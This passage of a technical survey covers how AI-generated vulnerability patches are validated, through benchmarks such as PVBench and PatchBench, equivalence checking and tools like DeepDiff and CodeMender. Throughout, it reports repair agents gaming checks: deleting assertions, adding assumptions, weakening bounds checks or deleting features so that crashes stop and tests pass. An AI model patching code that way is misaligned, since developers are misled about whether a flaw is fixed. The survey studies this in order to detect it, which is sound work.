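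The cheating also casts doubt on Meta's conclusion that more retries could bring more success. Llama 4 Maverick produced 73 patches, 44 on the first attempt and the rest after retries, with no clear levelling off by the tenth. However, success here means passing the first stage, and if retries encourage cheating, some of the extra patches should not be merged.

### PVBench: the developers' new tests

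Developers who fix a vulnerability often add a test for it, which usually checks that the program does what it should with the input that used to crash it. In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) used such tests to recheck generated patches. Their benchmark, PVBench, has 209 vulnerabilities from 20 C and C++ projects. They ran three repair agents with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 2,952 of the resulting patches stopped the crash and passed the project's existing tests. Of these, 1,250 (42%) failed the developers' new tests.

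One of the vulnerabilities was in PHP's `range()` function. The call `range(9.9, '0')` should count down from 9.9 in steps of one and return ten numbers. PHP gives each data type a code number, and the function checked whether both arguments were strings by adding their codes. Some other combinations of types have the same total, so the function treated a number as a string and crashed. The developers corrected this check, and the call now returns the ten numbers. A generated patch instead added a second check, just before the crash, that raises an error unless both arguments are strings. The patch passed all of PHP's existing tests but failed the new one.

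Yu and colleagues sorted the 1,250 failures into three groups, none of which separates out patches that deleted functionality. In 680 cases, the patch was in the right place but violated the program's specification, as in `range()`. In another 515, the patch changed a different function from the one the developers had fixed, and the other 55 patches failed because of poor coding practice. Some of the failures may be harmless. For example, a new test in the XML library libxml2 checks for the exact error message for a faulty schema, so a patch that safely rejected the schema with a differently worded message would fail.

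The new tests also missed some cases of check weakening. Yu and colleagues manually compared the 1,702 passing patches with the developers' fixes and found that 172 (10%) got around a check instead of fixing the defect. Some allocated far more memory than the program needed, so that a bad index would still fall inside the buffer. Others deleted an assertion, or changed a variable just before it so that the assertion would hold.

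Deleting such an assertion removes a run-time check, as in the compiled version of `get`. In 40 of the 209 cases, the reported vulnerability was an assertion that an input could trip, so deleting the assertion would necessarily end the report. If all 1,250 patches that failed were wrong, adding the 172 brings the share of wrong patches to 48%.

### PatchBench: current agents

The models tested in PVBench are also several generations old. In September 2026, Shen and colleagues tested 11 newer combinations of agent and model, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. Their benchmark, PatchBench, has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. In every task, the fix lies outside the functions on the crash stack trace. To stop models from reproducing fixes seen in training, Shen and colleagues moved each vulnerability into a newer version of its project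 and rewrote the code around it. They also reviewed every developer fix by hand and removed unrelated changes to produce a reference patch.

Two fuzzers supply the test inputs. One follows the path of the triggering input and then branches off, while the other explores the program more widely. Inputs that crash the vulnerable program but not the reference version are used to check whether the patch has removed the vulnerability. Inputs that crash neither are used to check whether the patch has kept the program's behaviour. On these, the patched program must not crash and must produce the same final output as the reference version, such as the same decoded values or files. Comparing final output avoids the objection about intermediate states. The patched program must also pass every unit test that the reference version passes.

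| Agent and model | Original crash gone | All related crashes gone | Behaviour preserved | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |

Across all 11 combinations, the agents stopped the original crash in 83.1% of tasks and solved 45.3%. Ranking agents only by rerunning the crash can put them in the wrong order. In the same open-source agent, OpenHands, GPT-5 stopped the crash in far more tasks than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer. Raising the budget limit from $5 to $25 per task did little to close the gap between crashes stopped and tasks solved, as the share Codex solved rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

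Comparing outputs caught patches that no other check caught. Without it, the solved rate would have been 8.1 percentage points higher on average. Shen and colleagues reviewed the 18 Codex patches that failed only this check and found that all were wrong. Of the Codex patches that passed every check, 7.1% still left part of the bug's cause in place. That is much better than the result for Meta's comparison, where 7 of the 12 accepted patches were wrong, although the agents and tasks also differed.

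Success rates also depend on how researchers set up the test. Le, Shi and Xing (2026) report in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* that prompting strategies, extra tools and detailed instructions noticeably raise success rates without bringing the patches closer to what developers would write. PatchBench's tasks are deliberately hard, so its rates are not an estimate for vulnerabilities in general.

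### More guards than deletions

None of these newer studies reports what share of patches were deletions, so they can't be compared directly with the 90% that Qi and colleagues found in 2015. But their partial counts suggest that the typical bad patch is now a guard, which is a check placed just before the operation that crashed.

Shen and colleagues examined the patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later check. Incomplete local guards made up 41 of Codex's 81 failures and 47 of Claude Code's 87. This group includes patches that add an early return, so it overlaps with functionality deletion. They treat removing the unsafe operation or the whole feature as a separate pattern but give no count for it. If each patch has one main pattern, deletions can account for at most 22 of Codex's 81 failures, because 41 were incomplete guards and the 18 patches they reviewed by hand belonged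 to other patterns.

Their example of a destructive deletion comes from nDPI, a library that analyses network traffic. Buttercup, one of the top three systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, had to fix a buffer overflow in code that extracts information about encrypted connections. It stopped the crash by deleting the entire extraction block.

PatchBench probably overstates the share of guards, because it includes only vulnerabilities whose cause is away from the crash. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) ran Codex and their own agent, Kumushi, with GPT-5.2 on 178 vulnerabilities selected without that restriction. The two agents produced 305 patches that stopped the crash, passed the existing tests and withstood 12 hours of fuzzing. Expert reviewers judged that 57 of these (19%) treated only a symptom, and 20 of the 57 were guards at the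 crash site.

Wang and colleagues derived nine categories of symptom fix from the patches, and none of them is deletion. Large deletions may therefore be rare among patches that pass this much testing. This evidence is indirect, though, because the reviewers judged whether a patch fixed the cause, and a patch can do that while also removing useful functionality.

A guard near the crash can be the right repair. Of the 248 patches the reviewers accepted as fixing the cause, 85 were bounds checks, like Patch A for `get`. A guard fails when the bad value comes from somewhere else, as Shen and colleagues show with a vulnerability in the Ruby interpreter mruby. The mruby compiler should pack a call's arguments into an array when there are 15 or more, but a wrong constant left them unpacked in one case. When mruby ran the compiled code, it treated the first argument as the array and read out of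 bounds.

The developers corrected the constant. An agent instead added a check at the point of the crash that the first argument is an array. If it is, the check passes and mruby treats the elements of that array as the full list of arguments. The program does not crash, but it computes with the wrong values.

### Patching without a reference

A repair tool is most useful before a developer has written a fix, when there is nothing to compare its patch with. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their full comparison is impossible when an agent patches a new vulnerability, and Yu and colleagues recommend theirs mainly for evaluating tools. Vulnerabilities that developers have already fixed can still help people choose an agent or train a better one. Meta suggests using its tooling as a reward signal in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from a score on each attempt. A reward based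 only on the first stage would teach the model to cheat, so the score would also have to reflect the comparison with the developer's fix.

The developers' fix can also be wrong. The commit that ARVO lists as the fix for one vulnerability in the graphics library Skia only changed the width of a data type. The change altered how the program interpreted the fuzzer's input, so the same file no longer caused a crash, but the defect remained. Shen and colleagues discarded tasks with such fixes. Because developers' patches are often incomplete, Wang and colleagues had their reviewers consult them without treating them as the right answer.

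When there is no reference, Shen and colleagues propose comparing the patched program with the vulnerable original. That could reveal a deletion like the one in nDPI, because the original extracts the connection information from ordinary traffic. It would not help with `range(9.9, '0')`, because the original crashes on that call and so cannot show whether the correct result is ten numbers or an error message.

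## Requiring the patched program to match the original on safe inputs

A vulnerable program is usually unsafe on only a small share of its inputs. On the rest, it mostly does what its users expect, so its behavior on those inputs can serve as a specification for the patched program. A tool can require the patched program to match the original on every input the original handled safely, and to be safe on all other inputs.

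### The constraint

P(x) is the behaviour of the original program on an input x, and P′(x) is the behaviour of the patched one. Requiring P′(x) = P(x) for every x would be too strict. P makes a bad memory access on a triggering input, so P′ would have to make it too, and only patches that preserve the vulnerability would pass.

The solution is to leave triggering inputs out of the comparison and ask only for safety on them:

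- If x is benign, then P′(x) = P(x).
- If x is triggering, then P′ runs safely on x.

The first condition is that the patched program and the original are equivalent on benign inputs. A benign input on which they differ is called a witness input, and one is enough to refute equivalence. *DEEPDIFF* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) gives almost the same definitions for testing AI-generated security patches. A verifier should also check safety on benign inputs, since a patch could make a new bad access and still return the old value.

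The subset argument no longer justifies a deletion, because equivalence requires the patched program to keep the original's executions on safe inputs and produce the same results. The verifier can check this because it now receives both programs.

### One symbolic input, two programs

A bounded model checker can test the first condition with a short harness, which is code that calls the functions under test. For the array function `get`, it could look like this:

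```
uint8_t i = any_byte();              // stands for all 256 values
assume(i < 8);                       // keep only the benign inputs
assert(get_new(i) == get_old(i));
```

The model checker treats the input `i` as symbolic, or unknown, and uses a solver to check whether any permitted value makes the assertion fail. Both versions receive the same value and read the same array. Any failing value the solver finds is a witness input. If it finds none, the two versions agree on every benign input, up to the search bound.

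For `get`, the condition `i < 8` describes the benign inputs exactly. Nobody has such a formula for a large program, but the harness can exclude the unsafe inputs by running the original first. Each bad access in the original sets a flag. The harness assumes the flag is clear, then compares the results of the two programs.

An assumption made Patch C misleading. This harness also contains one, but it is legitimate because it only limits the comparison, and a separate safety query covers the inputs it excludes. If the patched function `get_new` itself contained `assume(false)`, no execution would reach the comparison, and the check would pass vacuously. The same would happen if the function looped forever or called `exit(0)`, as GenProg's patch for `look` in effect did.

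The harness must remove assumptions from the patched code, treat an exit as a result to compare, and require the patched function to finish whenever the original does. If the functions write to memory, each needs its own copy of that memory, or the first call would change what the second one reads.

### The four patches again

Patch B returns −1 for every index. No element of the array is negative, so B differs from the original on all 8 benign inputs, and the solver can report any of them as a witness. Patches A, C and D return `a[i]` on all 8 and pass. The comparison cannot distinguish these three because they differ only on the 248 triggering inputs.

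The safety query has to distinguish them, which it can do only if the repair tool has no control over it. C and D originally passed the verifier because they changed what it checked. To prevent this, the developer can keep the specification where the tool cannot edit it, leave automatic bounds checking on, and verify the code that will run, in which `assume` has no effect. C and D then contain the same unguarded read as the original, and the model checker reports an index such as 200.

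| Patch | Equivalence on the 8 benign inputs | Fixed bounds check on the deployed code |
|---|---|---|
| A: bounds check | Pass | Pass |
| B: unconditional return | Fails on all 8 | Pass |
| C: added assumption | Pass | Fails on 248 inputs |
| D: assertion and check gone | Pass | Fails on 248 inputs |

Equivalence rejects the deletion and the fixed specification rejects the weakened claims, so a repair tool needs both. Even together, they leave the output on triggering inputs open. This version passes both checks:

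```
int get(uint8_t i) {
    return a[i & 7];                 // use only the lowest three bits of i
}
```

The patched function returns the right element for indexes 0 to 7. Larger indexes wrap round to a valid position, so index 200 returns `a[0]`. The function never reads out of bounds, but a caller with a corrupt index now gets an ordinary-looking element and has no way to notice the mistake. Comparing the patch with the original cannot settle whether that is acceptable, because the original had no sensible result for index 200. The same problem arose with PHP's `range(9.9, '0')`.

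### Counting good runs

Researchers in formal methods developed versions of this constraint long before language models wrote patches. In *Modular and Verified Automatic Program Repair*, Logozzo and Ball (2012) divide a program's executions into good and bad according to a chosen property. They define a verified repair as a change to the source that removes bad executions while increasing the number of good ones. Their method suggests repairs as the programmer writes code, using warnings from cccheck, a modular verifier that approximates the values variables can take.

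The phrase "increasing the number" needs a careful reading, because a simple count of good runs would favour Patch B, which deletes functionality. With memory safety as the property, the original `get` has 8 good runs and 248 bad ones, while Patch B has 256 good runs, all of which return −1, and no bad ones. Patch B fails only if a patch must also preserve the original's 8 good runs and their results, as equivalence on benign inputs requires.

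### Repair without regret

*Program Repair without Regret* (von Essen and Jobstmann, 2013) explicitly requires a repair to preserve the original program's correct runs. The paper studies reactive programs, which keep responding to inputs for as long as they run. Its main example is a program that controls the traffic lights at a crossing. When a sensor detects a car, the light for that street goes from red to yellow to green and back to red. The specification requires that the two lights never be green at the same time. The program violates it when both sensors detect a car while both lights are red, because the lights then change in step.

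An earlier repair method replaced the condition `sensor1`, which starts the first light's cycle, with an unknown and let a solver fill it in. The solver chose `false`, so the first light stays red forever and the two lights are never green together. This edit is a forced branch, one of Kali's three kinds of edit.

To exclude it, von Essen and Jobstmann put a lower and an upper bound on the repaired program. Let L(M) be the set of all input and output traces of the original program M, and L(φ) the set of traces that satisfy the specification φ. The program M′ is an exact repair if

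L(M) ∩ L(φ) ⊆ L(M′) ⊆ L(φ)

The right inclusion is ordinary verification. The left inclusion requires M′ to keep every trace on which M was already correct. The condition `false` violates the left inclusion because the original correctly lets cars through on the first street when the second is empty. An exact repair holds the first light at red only when the second light is also red and a car is waiting there.

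To search for a repair, the developer marks the faulty expression and supplies a list of possible replacements. The tool runs the original and a candidate side by side on the same inputs and checks the formula

φ ∧ (¬ψ ∨ eq)

Here φ applies to the candidate and ψ to the original, and eq means that their outputs always agree. For an exact repair, ψ equals φ. The candidate must then satisfy the specification on every input, and it may differ from the original only on inputs where the original violates it. If φ is the safety property, this is the constraint for security patches. The researchers slightly modified the model checker NuSMV so that it returns a replacement that leads to no counterexample.

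NuSMV's condition for the traffic lights is more complicated than the one above. As printed, it also keeps the first light red when the second is green and its sensor detects nothing. The original program let the first light turn yellow then, which can be safe, so the printed condition or program may not match what NuSMV checked.

The method found a correct repair in eight of ten experiments. The earlier method produced a degenerate repair in all but one of its experiments. In a model of a processor, for example, it fixed the reported fault but broke the AND instruction, which had worked before. Preserving the old behaviour took longer:

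| Example | Possible repairs | Time without preservation | Time with preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 255 | 0.155 s | 0.8 s |
| Binary search | 5 | 0.1 s | 0.56 s |
| Processor, 4 options | 4 | 0.5 s | 5 min 7 s |
| Processor, 25 options | 25 | 0.5 s | 18 min 5 s |

Von Essen and Jobstmann say their method is about ten times slower than the earlier one, which they attribute to degenerate repairs being easier to find. But in their timings, it took more than 2,000 times as long on the last example. All these examples are small models, and the tool was given the location of the fault in each.

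### When exact preservation is impossible

Both failures came from requiring the repair to preserve too much. For example, the specification for binary search requires a correct result only if the array is sorted. Any result on an unsorted array satisfies the specification, so every such run counts as correct. An exact repair would have to return whatever the faulty program returned on unsorted arrays, and none of the five candidates did. When the researchers had the tool preserve only the runs with a sorted array and a correct result, it found the right repair.

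This relaxed form uses a separate condition ψ to select the traces worth keeping:

L(M) ∩ L(ψ) ⊆ L(M′) ⊆ L(φ)

A function's precondition could serve the same purpose for a security patch. The patched program could then behave in any way on calls that violate the precondition but happen not to crash the original.

Exact repair can also fail because a reactive program must produce each output before its later inputs arrive. Von Essen and Jobstmann describe a program that copies an input signal to an output, with a specification that the output must eventually go high. While the input stays low, the original may still meet the specification later, so the repaired program has to keep copying. If the input never goes high, both programs violate the specification. The researchers avoid this by preserving only the runs in which the output goes high within the first n steps. The repaired program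 copies the input for n steps, then raises the output itself if it has not yet gone high.

A network server could face a similar difficulty. Suppose it sends half of a reply before it reads the part of the request that triggers the bad access. Until it reads that part, the request may still be safe, so the patched server has to either send the same half-reply or wait for the whole request.

### Qlose: preferring the closest repair

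The two inclusions classify each patch as acceptable or not. *Qlose* (D'Antoni, Samanta and Singh, 2016) instead measures how much each repaired program differs from the original and chooses the closest. The tool corrects students' programming exercises, where a repair that replaces the student's algorithm teaches little, even if it passes the tests.

In one exercise, a function must report whether a character `c` appears in a string `s` at any position up to `k`. The student's loop stops one position too early:

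```
for (int j = 0; j < k; j++)          // should be j <= k
    if (s[j] == c)
        return true;
return false;
```

Changing `j < k` to `j <= k` fixes the bug. Changing `s[j] == c` to `c == '?'` also passes all three tests, because each test searches for a question mark. The new condition is always true on those tests, so the edit has the same effect there as forcing the branch. Both edits change one expression, so a measure based only on edit size ranks them equally.

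Qlose therefore also compares executions. For each test that both the original and the repaired program pass, it aligns the two runs, counts the steps at which the current line or the value of any variable differs, and adds the difference in the runs' lengths. When the string is `aba?gc` and `k` is 5, the bad repair returns during the first pass through the loop. Its run is six steps shorter than the original's and differs at two of the remaining steps, so its distance is 8. The good repair's run is identical to the original's, so its distance is 0.

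D'Antoni and colleagues turn this into an optimisation problem for Sketch, a tool that fills in missing parts of a program. Passing the tests is a hard constraint. Qlose first finds the smallest number of expressions it has to change, and then minimises the total of the semantic distance and the size of the new expressions. They tried it on 11 programs of 4 to 10 lines, each with three to five tests, and judged by hand whether each repair matched what the student had probably intended:

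| What Qlose minimised | Intended repairs, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Size of the edit | 6 |
| Distance between executions | 6 |
| Both | 11 |

With both measures, Qlose solved every problem within 20 seconds. The sample is tiny, and D'Antoni and colleagues say that their prototype handles only programs tens of lines long.

For security patches, the reliance on tests is a more serious limitation. The distance covers only tests that the original already passes, so deleting a feature that no test uses does not increase it. GenProg and Kali were able to delete features for the same reason. Distance is also a preference rather than a requirement, so Qlose will accept a deletion if it finds no closer repair that passes the tests. It also penalises a correct repair that reaches the same outputs by different steps. Requiring equivalence on benign inputs allows such a repair and rules out the deletion,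 even if no test covers the deleted feature.

### When the original is a poor guide

Requiring equivalence on benign inputs assumes that the original's behaviour is worth keeping wherever no violation occurs. That assumption fails for the faulty overflow check in libtiff. The check wrongly rejected some inputs without crashing, so those inputs were benign, and any correct repair had to change how the program handled them. The constraint would therefore have rejected the correct repair as well as the tools' patch, which removed the check. Those two rejections alone would not distinguish the patches, although the safety query would report the overflow in the tools' patch.

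Developers sometimes change benign behaviour on purpose when they fix a vulnerability, so if an input makes the patched program behave differently from the original, someone still has to decide whether the difference is a fault.

The set of benign inputs also depends on the detector. Sarker and Lahiri define an input as benign if the original program showed no crash or sanitizer violation on it. Suppose a tool runs `get` without a sanitizer. With an index of 8, the function reads just past the end of the array, which often causes no crash, and returns whatever is stored there. If it doesn't crash, the tool would classify 8 as benign and require the patched function to return the same stray value, which would preserve the vulnerability. Patch A would fail because it returns −1, while Patches C and D would pass.

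A detector that is too sensitive causes the opposite problem. Some hash functions deliberately let unsigned integers wrap around. If the detector reports this wraparound as a violation, the inputs that cause it become triggering inputs, and a patch can return a wrong hash for them and still meet the requirement.

Whoever sets up the comparison also has to choose which outputs to compare. If a request handler writes its reply to a network connection and returns only a status code, comparing status codes could miss a patch that sends every user an empty page. Comparing all of memory would catch this, but it would also reject some correct patches, as AutoPatchBench's comparison of internal state can. For a security patch, the comparison should include whatever users or other programs can observe, such as returned values, files, network messages and exit codes. It should include internal state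 only if later code uses it.

### Patch specifications

Sometimes a developer wants a patch to change the behaviour on benign inputs and can say how. In *Patch Specifications via Product Programs*, Cadar, Schemmel and Sharma (2023) propose writing the intended change as an assertion about both versions, where `p` refers to a variable in the patched program and `p_prev` to the same variable in the old one. Their tool combines the two versions into a product program, which interleaves their instructions and gives each version its own variables. An ordinary fuzzer or symbolic-execution tool can then search the product program for inputs that violate the assertion.

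Their introductory example computes Fibonacci numbers. The faulty version starts the sequence at 1, 1, 2, 3, and the correct one at 0, 1, 1, 2. Equivalence would forbid the repair, because the old program runs safely and the repair changes nearly every answer. A patch specification can say instead that the new answer for n equals the old answer for n − 1:

```
assert(Fn == Fn_1_prev);
```

Cadar and colleagues wrote specifications for three real patches to GNU Coreutils, the standard command-line utilities on most Unix-like systems, and searched for violations with the fuzzer AFL++ and the symbolic-execution tool KLEE:

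- A patch to `ls` was supposed to reorganise code without changing its behaviour, so the specification required identical results. Both tools found violations. The patch had introduced a real bug, which reached an official release before a user reported it.
- A patch to `expr` added an error for integers that are too large or too small. The specification required the same integer as before whenever the new error did not occur. Both tools found a bug involving negative numbers, and after the developers' one-line fix they found no violation.
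- A patch to `seq` corrected the way it printed separators between numbers. The specification described how the old and new text should line up, and neither tool found a violation.

After the developers repaired the `ls` bug, AFL++ and KLEE still found differences, such as the path `/x//a` in the old version and `/x/a` in the new one. Cadar and colleagues think this causes no problem in `ls`. They suggest comparing the paths with a function that treats different spellings of the same path as equal, which is another way of choosing the output to compare.

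For `get`, a patch specification can also settle what equivalence leaves open:

```
assert(i >= 8 || r == r_prev);       // benign inputs: same result
assert(i < 8  || r == -1);           // triggering inputs: report failure
```

The second line rejects the version that wraps large indexes with `i & 7`. For libtiff, the specification could exempt only the inputs that the old check wrongly rejected. The tools' deletion would then fail on the sizes that the check had correctly rejected.

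Who writes the specification matters as much here as it does for Dafny contracts. If a language model wrote both the patch and the statement of what should change, it could write that `get` now returns −1 for every index, and Patch B would satisfy that statement. A developer could prevent this by writing the statement before the model sees the bug, or by approving it separately from the patch. Reviewing a one-sentence statement is easier than finding a missing feature in a long patch.

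### Proving equivalence at scale

No algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. A bounded model checker avoids this limit by checking only executions up to a fixed depth, so it can miss a deletion that takes effect later. If it unrolls a loop ten times and the patch drops every record after the tenth, it will find no difference between the two versions.

Larger programs also have too many paths to search, which Hu and colleagues list among the problems of symbolic execution. They note that formal analysis also needs an accurate model of the program, which is hard to build for real software. Product programs are also difficult because the two versions may run a loop a different number of times or interfere with each other's input and output. Cadar and colleagues built small test drivers for their experiments and describe building product programs automatically for large codebases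 as an open question.

A patch usually changes only a few lines, which should make equivalence easier to check. Von Essen and Jobstmann expected specialised equivalence checkers from hardware design to do well on repair, because the original and repaired programs share so much structure. A tool can also compare just the function that changed, which reduces the search but can produce false alarms. For example, if a correct patch moves a bounds check from a function into its callers, the function behaves differently when compared in isolation, even though the whole program works as before.

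Some repair tools already use related proofs. According to Hu and colleagues, SmartFix, which repairs smart contracts, uses a formal verifier and adds assertions that detect regressions. KARMA uses symbolic execution to decide whether a candidate function is equivalent to a known vulnerable one, but this check helps to find the vulnerability and does not compare a patch with the code it replaces.

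Language-model repair has mostly relied on weaker checks. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) describes validation, such as tests or run-time checks, as optional in the typical setting. ESBMC-AI, CORE, CodeCureAgent and PATCHISLAND do not try to prove equivalence. There seems to be no published figure for how many patches a language-model repair system rejects through equivalence checks on benign inputs.

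Sarker and Lahiri use a less demanding check, running both programs on a finite set of benign inputs. They call a patch "plausible" if the programs show no difference on that set. A single input that produces a difference proves that the behaviour changed, but finding none doesn't show whether the programs match on inputs outside the set.

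## DeepDiff and CodeMender: checking for lost behaviour without a reference fix

In October 2026, Sarker and Lahiri described DeepDiff, a tool that implements their finite comparison. DeepDiff needs the vulnerable program, a triggering input and the candidate patch, all of which exist before anyone has written a correct fix. It searches the benign inputs for a witness.

### A patch that rejects every valid name

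OpenSC is a collection of software for using smart cards. One of its functions, `new_file`, converts a name to a number and uses the number as an array index. In simplified form, the vulnerable code is:

```
if (map_str2int(name, &df_type))     // returns 0 on success
    return NULL;
file = init_file();
profile->df[df_type] = file;         // df_type may be too large
```

A name that converts to too large a number makes the function write outside the array. The developers added the missing upper bound. An incorrect patch that Sarker and Lahiri use as their main example also adds a bound, but its condition amounts to this:

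```
if (!map_str2int(name, &df_type) || df_type >= COUNT - 1)
    return NULL;
```

`COUNT` is the number of valid types. The `!` reverses the first test, so the function now returns NULL for every name that converts successfully. The bound is also one too low, although valid names never reach that test.

The triggering name also converts successfully, so the patched function rejects it and the crash stops. The patch builds and passes the project's tests, none of which checks that a valid name produces a file. It affects valid names the same way Patch B affects valid indexes in `get`.

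Comparing the patched program with the vulnerable original is enough to expose the fault. Given any valid name, the original creates a file and stores it, while the patched version returns NULL. A name that fails to convert might also expose the fault, because the reversed test lets it through to the bounds comparison.

### Recording and comparing writes

DeepDiff looks for such inputs in five steps:

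1. It generates inputs. The simplest method starts from the triggering input, replaces each pair of neighbouring bytes with small numbers, and then changes bytes at random.
2. It runs each input on the vulnerable program and discards those that cause a crash or a sanitizer violation. The remaining inputs are benign.
3. It runs both versions on the benign inputs and records each write to a variable in the affected function, which it identifies from the crash report or the patch.
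4. It normalises the two records. Memory addresses can change from run to run, so DeepDiff tries to ignore them, and it treats the same writes in a different order as equal.
5. It compares the records, and returns the first input for which they differ.

Recording one function takes fewer resources than recording the whole program, but the method still compares internal state, as AutoPatchBench does. Sarker and Lahiri acknowledge that a patch can cause a false alarm by renaming a variable, adding one or moving an assignment into a loop. The comparison can probably also miss a deletion that leaves the function's variables unchanged, such as removing a call that sends a reply.

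### Witnesses from a model that runs nothing

Mutating the triggering input is a poor way to find a witness for the OpenSC patch, because random bytes rarely form a valid name. A language model that reads the code can write one. Sarker and Lahiri used Claude Opus 4.6 for this. In the simpler method, they gave the model the patched code, the triggering input, the crash report and the test driver, and asked it for benign inputs that would reach the patched code.

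In their other method, Neuro-DeepDiff, the model compares the two versions without running either, though it can search and read the source code. It first works out which inputs reach the changed lines, then lists the paths through those lines that do not crash, and finally compares the two programs along each path. To report a regression, it must supply a condition on the input, the path through each version with every branch and assumption, and the resulting difference in behaviour. For the OpenSC patch, the condition could be that the name converts to a number within bounds. The paths separate at the `if`, after which one version creates a file and the other returns NULL.

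Sarker and Lahiri call such a report a candidate witness, because the model may be wrong. They noticed that the model invented regressions much more often when they did not require this structure, but they give no figures. A second model can turn a candidate witness into an actual input, which DeepDiff then runs on both versions.

### Results on mutated patches

To test DeepDiff, Sarker and Lahiri took 118 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 40 open-source projects from the CyberGym-E2E benchmark. To produce incorrect patches, they automatically altered the developers' fixes, for example by negating a condition, moving a bound by one or replacing a return value. They discarded the altered patches that still crashed on the triggering input, which left 385 candidates. Of these, 251 were wrong and 134 were the developers' own patches or equivalent to them.

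Running the patched programs on benign inputs and looking only for new crashes or failed builds caught 6% of the wrong patches. Comparing the two versions on the same inputs caught 64%, but also flagged 18% of the correct patches. Most of the wrong patches therefore ran without crashing on benign inputs but behaved incorrectly.

The source of the inputs made a large difference:

| Source of the evidence | Wrong patches flagged | Correct patches flagged |
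|---|---|---|
| Inputs made by mutating the triggering input | 10% | 6% |
| Inputs from a model given the code and crash report | 46% | 16% |
| Inputs from candidate witnesses for the same patch | 64% | 18% |
| Inputs from candidate witnesses for all patches | 71% | 30% |
| Neuro-DeepDiff alone, with nothing run | 79% | 19% |

Oddly, the model did better when nobody ran its witnesses. This may be partly because running them loses some correct findings. The model produced 3,039 candidate witnesses, and 2,898 of them became benign inputs. DeepDiff found a difference on 1,876 of those inputs, or 65%. In the other cases, the model may have been wrong, the input may not have followed the path the model described, or the record of writes may have missed a real difference. Running the programs also does little to remove false alarms when the developers actually changed the behaviour.

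The data may also favour a model that reads code. The patches change nine lines on average, and a reversed condition is easy to spot in a patch that short. Sarker and Lahiri acknowledge that the model's training data may have included similar vulnerabilities and patches.

None of the wrong patches came from a repair tool, so the experiment does not measure how well DeepDiff catches deletions written by a language model. Some deletions should be easier to catch than these mutations, because almost any input that uses a deleted feature would reveal the loss. But Sarker and Lahiri kept only vulnerabilities whose fix lies in the vulnerable function, while repair agents often edit a different one. Some of the mutations may change only what happens on inputs that trigger the vulnerability, such as which error code the program returns, and no benign input could reveal those.

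Nearly two thirds of the candidates in this experiment were wrong. If only 100 of 1,000 patches were wrong, and DeepDiff still flagged 64% of wrong patches and 18% of correct ones, it would flag 64 wrong patches and 162 correct ones. It would also pass the other 36 wrong patches, so passing its finite search does not prove equivalence.

### Correct fixes that look like regressions

Sarker and Lahiri attribute only 29% of the false alarms to the method of comparing writes. Many of the others probably arise because the developers deliberately changed benign behaviour, as two more OpenSC vulnerabilities illustrate.

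One was a use-after-free, in which a program reads memory it has already released. In simplified form:

```
if (!rv) {                           // the developers changed this test to rv < 0
    release(file);
    return_if_negative(rv);
}
n = file->size;
```

The variable `rv` holds the result of an earlier operation and is negative if that operation failed. `return_if_negative` stands for a line that logs an error and leaves the function only if `rv` is negative. When `rv` was zero, the old code released `file` and then read from it. When `rv` was negative, the old code skipped the block and continued without crashing. The fix makes the function release `file` and return an error when `rv` is negative, which the logged message, "Get challenge error", suggests the developers had always intended. But an input that makes `rv` negative counts as benign because the old program did not crash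 on it, so DeepDiff reports the correct fix as a regression.

The other vulnerability was in a loop that reads entries from a buffer and subtracts each entry's length from `len`, the number of bytes left. If an entry's length was exactly `len`, the subtraction went below zero and wrapped round to a very large number. The developers corrected the comparison from `>` to `>=` and added a condition that stops the loop once the current position reaches `len`. That condition can end the loop early on data the old program read without crashing. Sarker and Lahiri treat this change as intended, but a reviewer with only the witness would need to know the data format to tell whether the new program was skipping anything useful.

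Requiring stronger evidence removes some false alarms. When DeepDiff flagged a patch only if at least one candidate witness described an externally observable change, it flagged 13% of correct patches instead of 18%, and caught 62% of wrong patches instead of 64%. Asking a separate model whether each difference was intended produced a worse balance between false alarms and wrong patches caught. When Neuro-DeepDiff required at least 12 candidate witnesses to flag a patch, it produced no false alarms but caught only 16% of wrong patches.

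Sarker and Lahiri accept the remaining false alarms because they consider deploying a bad patch worse than making a developer review a good one. The witness makes this review easier. For the use-after-free, it would show the developer the case where the earlier operation failed.

### CodeMender's equivalence judge

CodeMender, Google DeepMind's repair agent, relies partly on a language model's judgement to check patches for regressions. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes a critique tool in which a model highlights and checks the differences between the original and modified code. In one example, the agent changes a function, a model judge configured to check functional equivalence reports a failure, and the agent uses the feedback to correct the change. CodeMender also has conventional tools such as fuzzing and differential testing, but Popa and Flynn do not explain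 how these tools' results affect the judge's verdict.

The example appears to come from preventive work on the image library libwebp, where CodeMender adds annotations that make the compiler insert bounds checks. These annotations should not change the program's behaviour when every access is in bounds. When CodeMender repairs a known vulnerability, the judge has to accept changes in behaviour on inputs that trigger the vulnerability and reject them on benign inputs. Popa and Flynn do not describe how it distinguishes the two.

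In its first six months, the project contributed 72 security fixes to open-source software. Human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it, so the 72 fixes do not show how often the judge was right. Popa and Flynn do not report how many patches the judge rejected, or how many it accepted but the reviewers rejected.

Google opened CodeMender to customers as a preview in July 2026. According to *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026), a model judge still checks that a fix does not disrupt existing functionality, and developers approve each patch before committing it. The product's fix command generates a patch, applies it to a copy of the code, builds the project, runs its unit tests, and then reruns the exploit (Google Cloud, *Fix code vulnerabilities and manage diffs*).

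The equivalence judge is not on that list, although it may run while CodeMender is generating the patch. The OpenSC patch that rejected every valid name passed the same kinds of check, so the judge or the developer would have to catch it. CodeMender normally asks the user to confirm each change to a file, but the user can turn this off and inspect the changes afterwards.

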